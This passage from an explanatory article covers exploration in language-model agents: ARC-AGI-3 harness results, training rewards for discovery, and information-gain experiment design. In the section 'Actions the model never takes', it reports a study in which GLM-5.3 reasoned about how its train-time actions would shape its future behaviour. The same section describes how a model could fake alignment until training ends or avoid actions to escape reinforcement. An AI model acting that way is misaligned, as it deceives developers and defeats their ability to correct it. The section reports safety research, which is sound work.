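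GPT-5.2 fell 43 points short of a perfect score even with a good log, and scored another 11 points lower when it explored for itself. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gaps were about 40 and 3 points. On these numbers, most of the errors came from something other than exploration, though Zhang, Huang and colleagues call active exploration a primary bottleneck. When they asked the models to write out their maps during exploration, they found that the models misread pictures. The maps also got worse over time, as the models lost track of things they had placed correctly. An agent that forgets where it has been will also explore badly, so these errors are hard to separate from poor exploration.

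### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, tests exploration together with the skills that depend on it. At each step, the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions. Nothing tells it what the shapes are, what the actions do or what counts as winning, and it earns no points along the way. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the agent must find information by acting, use it to build a model that predicts what will happen, work out the goal, and plan a route to it.

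For each level of each game, the score compares the number of actions the agent takes with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). People can solve all the games, but the baseline is demanding enough that OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average human tester would score only 48%.

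The score therefore penalises both agents that try too little to find the rule and agents that try everything. Thinking between actions does not lower the score, so the best strategy is to choose each test carefully and learn as much as possible from the result. More thinking also saved money for GPT-6 Astra, because the model finished levels in fewer moves and so needed fewer calls. On the standard harness, ARC Prize measured 38.6% at medium reasoning effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098.

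The best model score on these games at launch was 0.51%. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% on July 9 and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on July 24. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger reasoning, which allowed more independent exploration. Opus 5 translated the puzzles into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter from OpenAI. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

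The same table allows a rough comparison with ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles. Each puzzle includes a few worked examples, so the question contains all the evidence. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. A model can evidently be good at finding a rule in prepared examples and still fail when it has to produce the examples itself. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are also much longer than the puzzles, and part of the difference in scores came from how the harness handled that length.

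### What the harness keeps

Before the scores rose, ARC Prize examined the models' reasoning to find out why they scored so low. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that this analysis covered 160 runs and found recurring errors that explained why both models stayed below 1%.

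OpenAI's researchers read through some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and at first saw the same thing, a model that thought for a long time about each move and made little progress. They concluded that much of the confusion came from two features of the official harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. If each cell of the grid takes one character, a single frame takes 4,096, and the model could see at most its last 42 frames.

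OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning from one action to the next and replaced truncation with compaction, which summarizes the model's long history so the game can continue from the summary. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

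ARC Prize now publishes results for both arrangements. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning in a form only the provider can read, and compacts long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard scores that ARC Prize gave with its yearly results on December 4. The right-hand column below shows the highest score ARC Prize lists for each model, which for the OpenAI and Google models came with the adapter.

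| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the differences of 16 to 48 points come from what information the model can keep. Exploration builds on earlier results. A test is meant to eliminate a hypothesis, so an agent that has lost its list of hypotheses learns little from the test and may run it again. The bandit player with the raw list had a milder form of the same problem, since its prompt contained the evidence but not the conclusions to draw from it.

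Other harnesses go further and supply a method of exploring. Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues, makes the model write the rules of the game as a program. The model first decides which shapes are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes code that predicts how each action changes them, checks the code against everything that has happened so far, and corrects it where the predictions were wrong. Once the program fits, the model can plan by searching inside it. Search adds variety, as temperature does, but is more useful here because the agent can try thousands of action sequences in the program without taking any actions in the game.

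With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games, compared with 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. The 95.4% is somewhat inflated because the researchers took any game on which the model scored below 80, reran it at a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reports a similar increase for Claude Opus 5, from 30% to 100%, with an agent system called AVO.

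Open models benefit too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent entered in ARC Prize's yearly competition, built on an open model that had to run offline on one graphics card. The agent tests its ideas about a game in short batches of actions and writes confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files, which remain when its context fills up. The system has no learned exploration policy, and nobody trained it on the test games, although one of the selected entries switched after six hours to weights trained with reinforcement learning. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The competition's paper prize went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, whose system, as Faisal describes, stores everything the model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code.

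Better models account for most of the rise in the best score on the official settings, from 0.51% in March to 81.2% in November, so the ability to explore can't be attributed to the harness. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games as compact logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state, which is close to what Schema makes weaker models do. The scores don't show where this habit came from. A developer may have trained a model on interactive games, in which case its training did reward exploration. The results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol, at least, could already form and test hypotheses but did so reliably only when the harness kept its conclusions and gave it a procedure to follow.

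These procedures suit ARC-AGI-3 particularly well because its games are turn-based and have rules simple enough for a short program to reproduce the whole history. A wrong rule therefore soon leads to a wrong prediction. A website or a large code repository can't be described so compactly, so an agent there would have to judge which findings matter enough to write down.

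## Training rewards for discovering more of the environment

A harness can supply notes and a procedure for exploring, but developers who can retrain the model may prefer to train it to explore. Reinforcement learning on task reward doesn't reliably do this and can weaken the model's existing tendency to explore. Developers can add an intrinsic reward, a training score for gathering information that is separate from the task score, but they then have to decide what counts as new information. Researchers have tried rewarding text that the model was unlikely to write, penalising repeated observations, and checking which facts on a prepared list the agent has found.

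### How task reward can train exploration away

Ye and colleagues told agents to explore three text environments for up to 100 steps, without giving them a task. The environments were ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a game about gathering materials and combining them by recipes that the agent has to discover. The researchers measured coverage, the share of a list of locations, objects and possible actions that the agent found. After GRPO training on task reward alone, average coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, and from 22.2% to 12.6% for the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

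Some of this loss comes from agents stopping early. Qwen2.5-7B explored ScienceWorld for 63 steps on average before task training and 7 after. In the ALFWorld bedroom where the exploration-trained agent spent 49 steps, the task-trained agent declared itself done at its first step. It then wrote a general description of household environments, ending with a remark that it needed to explore to learn more. But early stopping doesn't explain all of the loss, because in ALFWorld the task-trained Qwen3-4B took more steps than the original model (36 against 19) and still found slightly less.

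The way GRPO compares attempts may explain this. Suppose two of eight attempts at the knife game succeed, and one of them opened several drawers along the way. Both receive a reward of 1, so opening the drawers earns nothing extra. Opening drawers also uses up steps, so attempts that do a lot of it will tend to reach the step limit more often and receive 0. Over many groups, the updates unintentionally make such actions less likely. The agent also never trains without a task, so it has no reason to carry on when there is nothing to achieve.

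Task training can also narrow behaviour until performance collapses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a bandit, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Frozen Lake, a grid-crossing task in which moves have partly random results. On the bandit and Sokoban, the reward rose at first and later collapsed. Early in the bandit training, the model reasoned in varied ways about what the names of the options might mean, but later it repeated the same phrases and made the same choice. The researchers call this the Echo Trap. Because the model learns from its own output, a phrase that happened to come before a reward appears in more of the next round's attempts.

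The spread of rewards among attempts at the same game often shrinks before the average reward falls. In a Frozen Lake run with PPO, the standard deviation dropped sharply at about step 40 of training, and the average reward collapsed at about step 90. A small spread also leaves GRPO little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore had the training program sort the starting states by the spread of their rewards and discard those with the least. When the program kept the top 75%, PPO training on Frozen Lake remained stable for 140 steps instead of 100, and when it kept the top 50%, training never collapsed. The benefit for GRPO was modest. Like active learning, this filter selects the cases whose outcome is most uncertain, but the training program does the selecting after the agent has acted, and the agent gets no extra reward for exploring.

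### Keeping the agent's choices varied

A common way to prevent such narrowing is to reward randomness in the model's choices, measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability the model gives to token v, and the sum runs over all tokens. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of its next token and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EPO*, argue that entropy in agents working over 30 or more turns tends to swing up and down during training rather than only fall. They gave early turns a larger entropy bonus than late ones, hoping the agent would explore first and exploit later. The agent did worse, and its early turns were no more random than before because the same weights produce every turn.

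Their method instead keeps entropy close to its own past average. The training program records the average entropy H̄ over all earlier training steps and sets an acceptable range around it, from κₗH̄ to κᵣH̄. Each token whose entropy H lies outside the range adds a penalty:

P = max(0, κₗH̄ − H) + max(0, H − κᵣH̄)

Suppose the past average entropy is 1.0 and the range runs from 0.5 to 1.5. A token with entropy 0.2 then adds 0.3 to the penalty, a token with entropy 1.9 adds 0.4, and a token with entropy 0.8 adds nothing. The ordinary entropy bonus remains. The weight on the penalty starts at twice its minimum and declines during training.

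The gains depended heavily on the underlying training method. On ScienceWorld, adding the new penalty raised average success after training from 38.4% to 96.8% with PPO, but only from 81.6% to 83.8% with GRPO. On ALFWorld, it raised success from 63.3% to 75.8% with GRPO and from 72.3% to 73.4% with PPO. The largest gain seems to come from fixing an unstable training run, since GRPO did well on ScienceWorld without the penalty. Success rates are also hard to compare across papers, since Ye and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-7B on ScienceWorld with GRPO and got 43.9%, compared with 81.6% here.

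Xu and colleagues report success and entropy, but not how much of the environment their agents saw. High entropy doesn't guarantee wide coverage, because an agent can word its thoughts in many ways and still walk to the same cabinet, or choose at random among drawers it has already opened.

### Rewarding unusual output

One kind of intrinsic reward goes to the particular text that the model found surprising. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, (short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration) tested this on mathematics problems. Their bonus for an answer of T tokens is

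B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | earlier tokens, question)

where π is the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. An answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, and one whose tokens each had a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. Unlike the entropy bonus, which is the same whichever token the model goes on to choose, this score depends on what the model wrote. The reward for training is then

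r̃ = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the task reward, α scales the bonus, κ limits it to a fraction of the task reward, and ω is a weight that changes during training. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, κ is 10 and ω is 1, the bonus is at most 0.1. A wrong answer then scores −0.9 if it was unusual enough and close to −1 if the model was sure of it, so training penalizes confident mistakes most. Among right answers, the unfamiliar ones get the largest bonus.

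On a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the bonus raised average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. The model trained with the bonus improved more slowly at first but later overtook the one trained without it. It also remained more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a difference that ordinary training erased.

Dai and colleagues based the bonus for PPO on disagreement instead of surprise. They gave the network that predicts rewards several outputs, trained each on a different random part of the data, and used the standard deviation of their predictions as the bonus. The outputs disagree most where there is little data, and their average disagreement fell steadily during training. With 16 outputs, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6%, but with two it barely rose.

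They tried these signals because a reward based on counting had failed. They had planned to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, sort these lists into cells, and reward answers that fell into rarely visited cells. But most answers landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts did not distinguish one line of reasoning from another.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can raise a token-level novelty score by writing incoherent text. The experiment also used mathematics problems, which have no environment to discover, so it shows only that the bonus makes reasoning more varied in a useful way. In the knife game, an agent could earn the bonus by announcing another trip to cabinet 1 in an odd way. Failed attempts in this game would get no bonus, because they score 0 and the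 limit on the bonus, |r|/κ, is then also 0. Groups in which every attempt fails would still teach the model nothing, unless the developer scored failures as −1.

Researchers also disagree about whether to encourage uncertainty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes one camp that trains models to be more certain, arguing that pretraining has already given them most of the knowledge they need. The other camp, in which the survey places CDE, warns that this makes a model settle too early. The first argument is plausible for mathematics problems whose solutions the model partly learned in pretraining, but it doesn't apply to finding out what is in a drawer, because becoming more certain doesn't reveal the contents.

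### Penalising repeated observations

Observations from the environment are a more direct sign of discovery. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep a memory of every distinct observation in the current episode. If an action produces an observation already in memory, the training program lowers the reward for that step by γ, which they set at 1/40 of the reward for success. Otherwise, it adds the observation to the memory and gives no bonus.

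Take an episode with 10 observations, 4 of which repeat earlier ones. The penalty is 4 × 1/40 = 0.1, so a success would be worth 0.9 instead of 1. The agent has seen 10 − 4 = 6 different observations. Dupty and colleagues also connect the number of repeats to the entropy of the episode, which here measures how evenly the agent's observations are spread over the different things it saw. For L observations with D repeats, they prove that

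log L − ((D + 1)/L) · log(D + 1) ≤ H ≤ log(L − D)

With L = 10 and D = 4, the entropy lies between 1.50 and 1.79 nats. Without repeats, it would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

An agent at the lower end received one message, such as "Nothing happens", five times and five other observations once each. An agent that revisited four places once each would have an entropy of 1.75, the highest possible for 10 observations of six kinds. Both agents lose 0.1, although the first was stuck and the second may have been checking something useful.

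All failed actions in ALFWorld return the same message, so the first failure in an episode carries no penalty and each later one carries a penalty of 1/40, whichever action failed. This discourages the agent from trying commands that can't work in its situation, such as cleaning a knife far from the sink. Dupty and colleagues argue that the agent loses no information by avoiding these commands, because a failed command leaves the environment unchanged. That is doubtful for an agent that is trying to learn the rules. The bedroom explorer learned two different rules from two failed commands, and this reward would have penalized the second failure as a repeat.

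Dupty and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with PPO and this penalty for 300 training steps. The model succeeded in 94.0% of ALFWorld games, compared with 86.7% for GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares steps taken from the same state in different attempts. On WebShop, the rates were 78.3% and 65.0%. In a separate measurement on ALFWorld, 11.5% of steps were repetitive with the penalty and 45.3% with GiGPO, where a step counted as repetitive if its action or its observation had already occurred in the episode.

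The 86.7% comes from GiGPO's original publication. The researchers also trained GiGPO themselves with its latest code and ran both agents on the same 128 episodes. The penalised agent succeeded in 95.3% of them and GiGPO in 89.1%, a slightly smaller difference than with the published figure. Observations already seen made up 8.7% of those returned to the penalised agent and 16.7% of those returned to GiGPO. GiGPO's episodes averaged 15 steps in this test and 32 in the measurement that gave 45.3%, so the large fall in repetition from that figure partly reflects a weaker baseline. In rooms that neither agent had met in training, the penalised agent had a larger lead, succeeding in 94.5% of episodes against GiGPO's 82.8%.

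The best evidence for the penalty comes from an experiment in which two copies of the model trained for 100 steps on the same games with the same settings, one with the penalty and one without. The table shows their results afterwards on 128 episodes in familiar rooms.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Steps that returned an observation already seen | 59.3% | 37.0% |
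| Different locations visited per episode | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| Impossible actions per episode, after the first | 9.9 | 4.7 |

The order of events during training also suggests that wider search led to the higher success. At step 50, the two copies succeeded about equally often in training, 21.3% without the penalty and 20.7% with it. But the penalised copy had already met about 65,700 different combinations of game and observation, compared with about 50,400 for the other copy. The difference in training success appeared later and reached 7 percentage points by step 100. Each copy was trained only once, so it is unclear how much the result would vary with another random start.

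The method compares observations by exact text. This works in ALFWorld because the game builds its replies from fixed templates, and in WebShop because an impossible click returns the same page. On an ordinary website, a clock or a changing advertisement would make every page look new, so the agent could keep revisiting the same pages without losing any reward. Rewards for prediction error have a related weakness, called the noisy-TV problem. Dupty and colleagues suggest comparing meanings instead of words in such environments, but didn't test this. It would require choosing how similar two pages must be to count as the same, and a poor choice could hide real discoveries, as the cells did in the mathematics experiment.

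### Rewarding facts on a checklist

A developer who knows the environment can list what there is to find. Ye and colleagues do this with exploration checkpoints. For a list of M checkpoints c₁ to c_M and a trajectory τ, coverage is

ECC(τ) = (1/M) Σ 1[cᵢ ∈ τ]

where 1[cᵢ ∈ τ] is 1 if the agent found checkpoint i during the trajectory and 0 if it didn't. Suppose that the list for the knife kitchen contained only the contents of its 25 places. The successful 16-action run, which saw inside or on top of six of them, would score 0.24. An agent that opened every drawer and cabinet would score 1, even if it never cleaned a knife.

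A program builds the real lists from the game engine's internal records. It goes through the states the agent could reach, collects the locations, objects and valid actions, and removes duplicates and items it classes as irrelevant. A location counts once the agent receives its description, an object when it appears in an observation after the agent interacts with something, and an action when the agent carries it out successfully. The program checks these by matching text, so no language model has to judge the exploration. A failed action earns no reward, even if the agent learns from it. The penalty for repeated observations likewise gives the agent no credit for finding out what doesn't work.

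Coverage then serves as the reward in ordinary GRPO, where each group is eight attempts to explore the same environment without a task. Their scores usually differ, so the model has something to learn from even when it can't yet complete any task. Each training batch mixes these exploration episodes with task episodes, which earn 1 for success and 0 for failure. The default is five task episodes to one exploration episode.

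The trained agent can use a procedure called explore-then-act, in which it first explores the environment for a fixed number of steps without knowing the task. It then writes a summary of what it found, such as where things are, what each action requires and which attempts failed. The harness puts the summary into the prompt along with the task, and the agent begins the task. The table compares average success rates (%) across ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft for explore-then-act and for starting on the task directly.

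| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-7B, explore first | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, explore first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Task reward only | 68.4 | 67.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Exploration reward only | 39.0 | 43.1 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Both, 5 to 1 | 70.9 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Exploring before the task helped models trained on exploration and slightly hurt the others. The full method scored about 5 points higher than task training without an exploration phase. More than half of that gain remained when the agent started the task directly, so exploration training also changed how the models worked on tasks. In failed attempts, 63.4% of actions were repeats after task training, compared with 24.9% after mixed training. The task-trained model never recovered from an error in these attempts, while the model with mixed training recovered from 20.1% of its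 errors.

In one pair of runs, the agents had to cool a mug and put it on the coffee machine. The agent with a thorough summary finished in seven steps. The task-trained agent, whose summary was uninformative, searched the kitchen at length, found the mug, and ended by trying five times in a row to cool it with the fridge while elsewhere in the room. Ye and colleagues also altered ALFWorld in three ways, by moving objects, changing what an action requires, and adding objects that resemble the target. Success fell least for the model that had mixed training and explored first.

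These gains are modest, and the comparison favours exploring first because the agent that explores gets more steps in the environment than the agent that starts the task directly. These extra steps would be easier to justify if one exploration served many tasks in the same environment.

### How much exploration is enough

A little exploration can be worse than none. In another ALFWorld test, one model explored for a set number of steps and gave its summary to an untrained Qwen3-4B, which succeeded 30.9% of the time without a summary. Summaries from 10 steps of exploration lowered that rate, whether the explorer had task training or mixed training. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to noise from insufficient exploration. A summary written after 10 steps in a kitchen with 25 places covers only a small part of it, and the model that reads it may give that part too much weight. With larger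 budgets, the explorer with mixed training found more than the task-trained one, and its summaries helped more.

The 100-step test shows the same pattern across models. Qwen3-4B again did the tasks, with summaries from different explorers.

| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, task-trained | 12.6% | −1.2 |
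| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, task-trained | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Every explorer that found less than a third of the list did some harm, and the two that found about half or more helped. Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly all of its 100 steps in ScienceWorld and TextCraft. But using most of the steps isn't enough, since Llama 3.1 8B used 97 in ScienceWorld and found only a third of the list.

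Opus 4.5 explored this well with only a prompt, so a strong model doesn't need the checklist training, at least in environments like these. The models that Ye and colleagues trained have 4 and 7 billion parameters. Dupty and colleagues, whose model is even smaller, expect larger models to show fewer of the failures they were trying to correct. Rewards for discovery may therefore matter most for small models that have to run cheaply. The result doesn't show where Opus 4.5 got the ability, and its training may well have rewarded something similar.

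The method's main limit is its checklist. Someone has to know the environment before the agent explores it, and a developer with a complete list could often put the facts straight into the prompt. However, only the training environments need checklists. If the agent learns a general habit of looking around there, it can explore places that nobody has catalogued. The tests support this only in part, because the agents were tested in the same three kinds of environment they trained in. Ye and colleagues add that many real environments are too large to explore in advance, so an agent there would have to explore with its task in mind. Their reward also lacks the advantage of methods that give credit across episodes, because it doesn't depend on whether a discovery helped with a later task.

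### Weighing discovery against the task

Any reward for discovery can compete with the reward for completing the task. Suppose an agent received 1 for success and 0.05 for each new observation. Succeeding in 16 steps, all with new observations, would score 1 + 16 × 0.05 = 1.8, while exploring the house for 50 steps, all with new observations, would score 2.5 without completing the task. Training would then favor exploring over completing the task. Penalizing repeats instead avoids this, because exploring without succeeding scores at most 0, while succeeding without repeats scores 1.

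A penalty can still be too large. If each repeat loses 1/10 of the success reward, a success with 12 repeats scores −0.2, less than a failure with no repeats. Dupty and colleagues found that this penalty made training unstable, 1/100 made no difference, and only 1/40 gave a clear improvement. The useful range may therefore be narrow, and it could be different in an environment with longer episodes.

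The right weight also changes during training. Dai and colleagues found that a bonus of constant strength gave no gain on average. Reducing it gradually helped a little, and the best schedule kept it strong early on and then removed it abruptly.

GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. When all attempts in a group earn the same task reward, only the exploration bonuses differ, and the division cancels their scale. Bonuses of 0.01 and 0.02 then produce the same update as bonuses of 0.1 and 0.2. A small weight therefore limits the bonus's effect on the update only in groups where some attempts succeed and others fail.

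Ye and colleagues reward exploration episodes only for coverage and task episodes only for success, instead of adding the two rewards together. The balance then depends on how many episodes of each kind the model practises. When Qwen3-4B explored before attempting each ALFWorld game, it succeeded in 54.4% of games after training on exploration episodes only, 83.9% with one task episode to three exploration episodes, 92.7% with five to one, 91.0% with ten to one, and 84.3% with task episodes only. The results for five to one and ten to one are within each other's margins of error, so a developer needn't find the exact ratio as long as most episodes are task episodes.

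Yang and colleagues report that training was also more stable in older reinforcement learning work when exploration and exploitation had separate policies. They note that most current methods for language models use fixed weights, which may not carry over to other tasks, and that nobody has compared the intrinsic rewards they survey on a shared benchmark. The three kinds of reward described here have not been compared that way either. The bonus for unusual output has reported results only on mathematics, and the other two were used with different models and training methods.

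### Actions the model never takes

Like task reward, all of these rewards can strengthen only what the model already does some of the time. If none of the eight explorers in a group opens a drawer, the checklist's credit for opening it has no effect. Yang and colleagues describe the general difficulty as having to discover rare, coherent sequences of actions before learning can properly begin. Intrinsic rewards make this easier by giving credit for small steps, such as a first visit to a new place, but the model still has to take each step by chance or from prior knowledge.

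What a model does during training therefore affects what it becomes, and some models now take this into account. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe transcripts from routine tests at Apollo Research, a lab that evaluates AI systems for safety. Although the tests didn't mention training or future models, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its answers might serve as training data and that a bad action now could become more likely later. This sometimes influenced what it did when it believed it was in training. The researchers' best guess is that the habit developed during reinforcement learning, out of reasoning about how to obtain reward.

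In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect other goals in the same way, by behaving as its developers wish until training ends. A model that reasons like this could also deliberately avoid an action during training, so that training could not reinforce it. A coverage score would reveal this only if the action was on the list.

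## Choosing actions for what they will teach

Rewards for discovery arrive only after the agent has acted. An agent with a model that predicts how its environment will respond to its actions can estimate in advance what an action would teach it, so it can have a reason to try something it has never done before. It predicts the possible results of each action, chooses the action it expects to improve its predictions most, observes what happens, updates the model and repeats the process.

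### Four boxes and a key

Suppose one of four closed boxes holds a key, and the agent considers each box equally likely. The entropy formula for a model's next token also measures the agent's uncertainty about the key, with p now the probability it gives to each box. Base-2 logarithms give the entropy H in bits. Four boxes at 1/4 each give 2 bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions with even odds. The expected information gain of an action a is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result o:

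gain(a) = H(now) − Σ P(o | a) · H(after o)

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits this measure to Lindley, who proposed it in 1956 for judging experiments.

Opening one of the four boxes reveals the key with probability 1/4, leaving no uncertainty. With probability 3/4 the box is empty and three candidates remain, with an entropy of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so opening a box yields 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. A test that shows which half of the boxes holds the key always leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of entropy, so it yields 1 bit. An agent that maximises information gain therefore runs the test first.

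With four boxes, two tests always locate the key, but the agent must then open the box, for a total of three steps. Opening boxes one by one takes 2.5 steps on average, and so does running one test and then opening the remaining candidates. Starting with a test, though more informative, therefore doesn't get the agent the key any sooner on average. With 16 boxes, opening them one by one takes 8.5 steps on average, while running three tests that each halve the candidates and then opening the remaining boxes takes 4.5.

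### Prediction error, learning progress and information gain

Calculating information gain requires a list of possible environments and a probability for each. These are easy to specify for boxes but usually impossible to specify for a website, so researchers have also used two signals that need only predictions. Let p₀ be the agent's probabilities before it learns from an observation o, and p₁ its probabilities afterwards.

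- Prediction error is −log₂ p₀(o), which is large when the agent gave the observation a low probability.
- Learning progress is log₂ p₁(o) − log₂ p₀(o), the improvement in the agent's prediction of o once it has learned from it.
- Information gain is Σ p₁(h) log₂ (p₁(h) / p₀(h)), summed over the hypotheses h about the environment. It measures how far the agent's beliefs moved.

All three signals equal log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits if the agent opens a box and finds it empty, and 2 bits if it finds the key. They differ only when the environment contains noise. Suppose the environment also has a button that lights one of eight lamps at random, and the agent already knows this. The table gives the average value of each signal, in bits, for the agent's first action.

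| Action | Prediction error | Learning progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open one box | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Test which half holds the key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Press the lamp button | 3 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep pressing the lamp button, because each press earns another 3 bits. This is the noisy-TV problem, named after an imagined agent that sits in front of a television showing static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) explains it as a confusion between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks with more data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment that no amount of data removes. Average prediction error is the sum of the two, but only the epistemic part is worth exploring. A coding agent could fall into the same trap with a software test that passes or fails at random.

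*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a literal version of the thought experiment. The researchers put a TV in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The TV greatly slowed learning in agents rewarded for prediction error, although some still learned to reach the maze's reward consistently after long training.

Noise does less harm when the developer excludes it from what the agent must predict. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a test on a grid of 900 cells, half of which returned 200 random bits on every visit. One method, random network distillation, rewards the agent for inputs on which a trained network still fails to match a fixed, randomly initialised one. The final prediction error on the learnable half was 6.8 when the input was the noisy observation and 2.2 when it was the agent's state.

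Information gain avoids the lamp trap only if the agent seeks information about the right thing. In the table, the hypotheses are about the key. If the agent also counted "which lamp is lit" as a hidden fact, every press would yield 3 bits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fair die. If the agent tries to learn the state of the world, including the face that came up, each throw yields ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the agent could keep throwing the die forever.

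Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that several rewards can lead even a perfectly optimised agent to choose noise. In their example, an alarm will ring once after an unknown delay or never. At the start, the agent either inspects the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, or keeps the display, which shows random digits and colours. Inspecting is strictly more informative, because the inspecting agent could generate the random display itself. Yet the best policy under a prediction-error reward always skips the inspection. They show that some rewards for changes in belief also favour inferior policies. Total undiscounted information gain over the whole run rewards every real improvement if there are finitely many possible environments and the agent gives none of them a probability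 of zero.

### Letting a program choose the experiment

The calculation needs a list of plausible hypotheses, which a language model can supply. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026), the model writes candidate rules in English, along with executable Python versions. A program gives more weight to rules that fit the evidence better and have shorter descriptions. The model then proposes several experiments, and the program picks the one with the highest expected information gain across the current rules.

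The researchers mainly wanted to reproduce how people learn, but they also tested a shopping assistant that asks a customer questions to find out which product on a list the customer wants. It asked more informative questions than a model prompted directly or with ReAct, and it was more likely to find the product. *BED-LLM* (2025) likewise reports substantial improvements from choosing questions by expected information gain.

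Some evidence suggests that choosing is the step models do badly. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), found that models proposed and revised hypotheses well but did not consistently beat random guessing at proposing experiments. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a reasoning model often wrote that it intended to explore, but this didn't match how much information its experiments gained. The two became positively correlated when the model had a tool that calculated statistical uncertainty.

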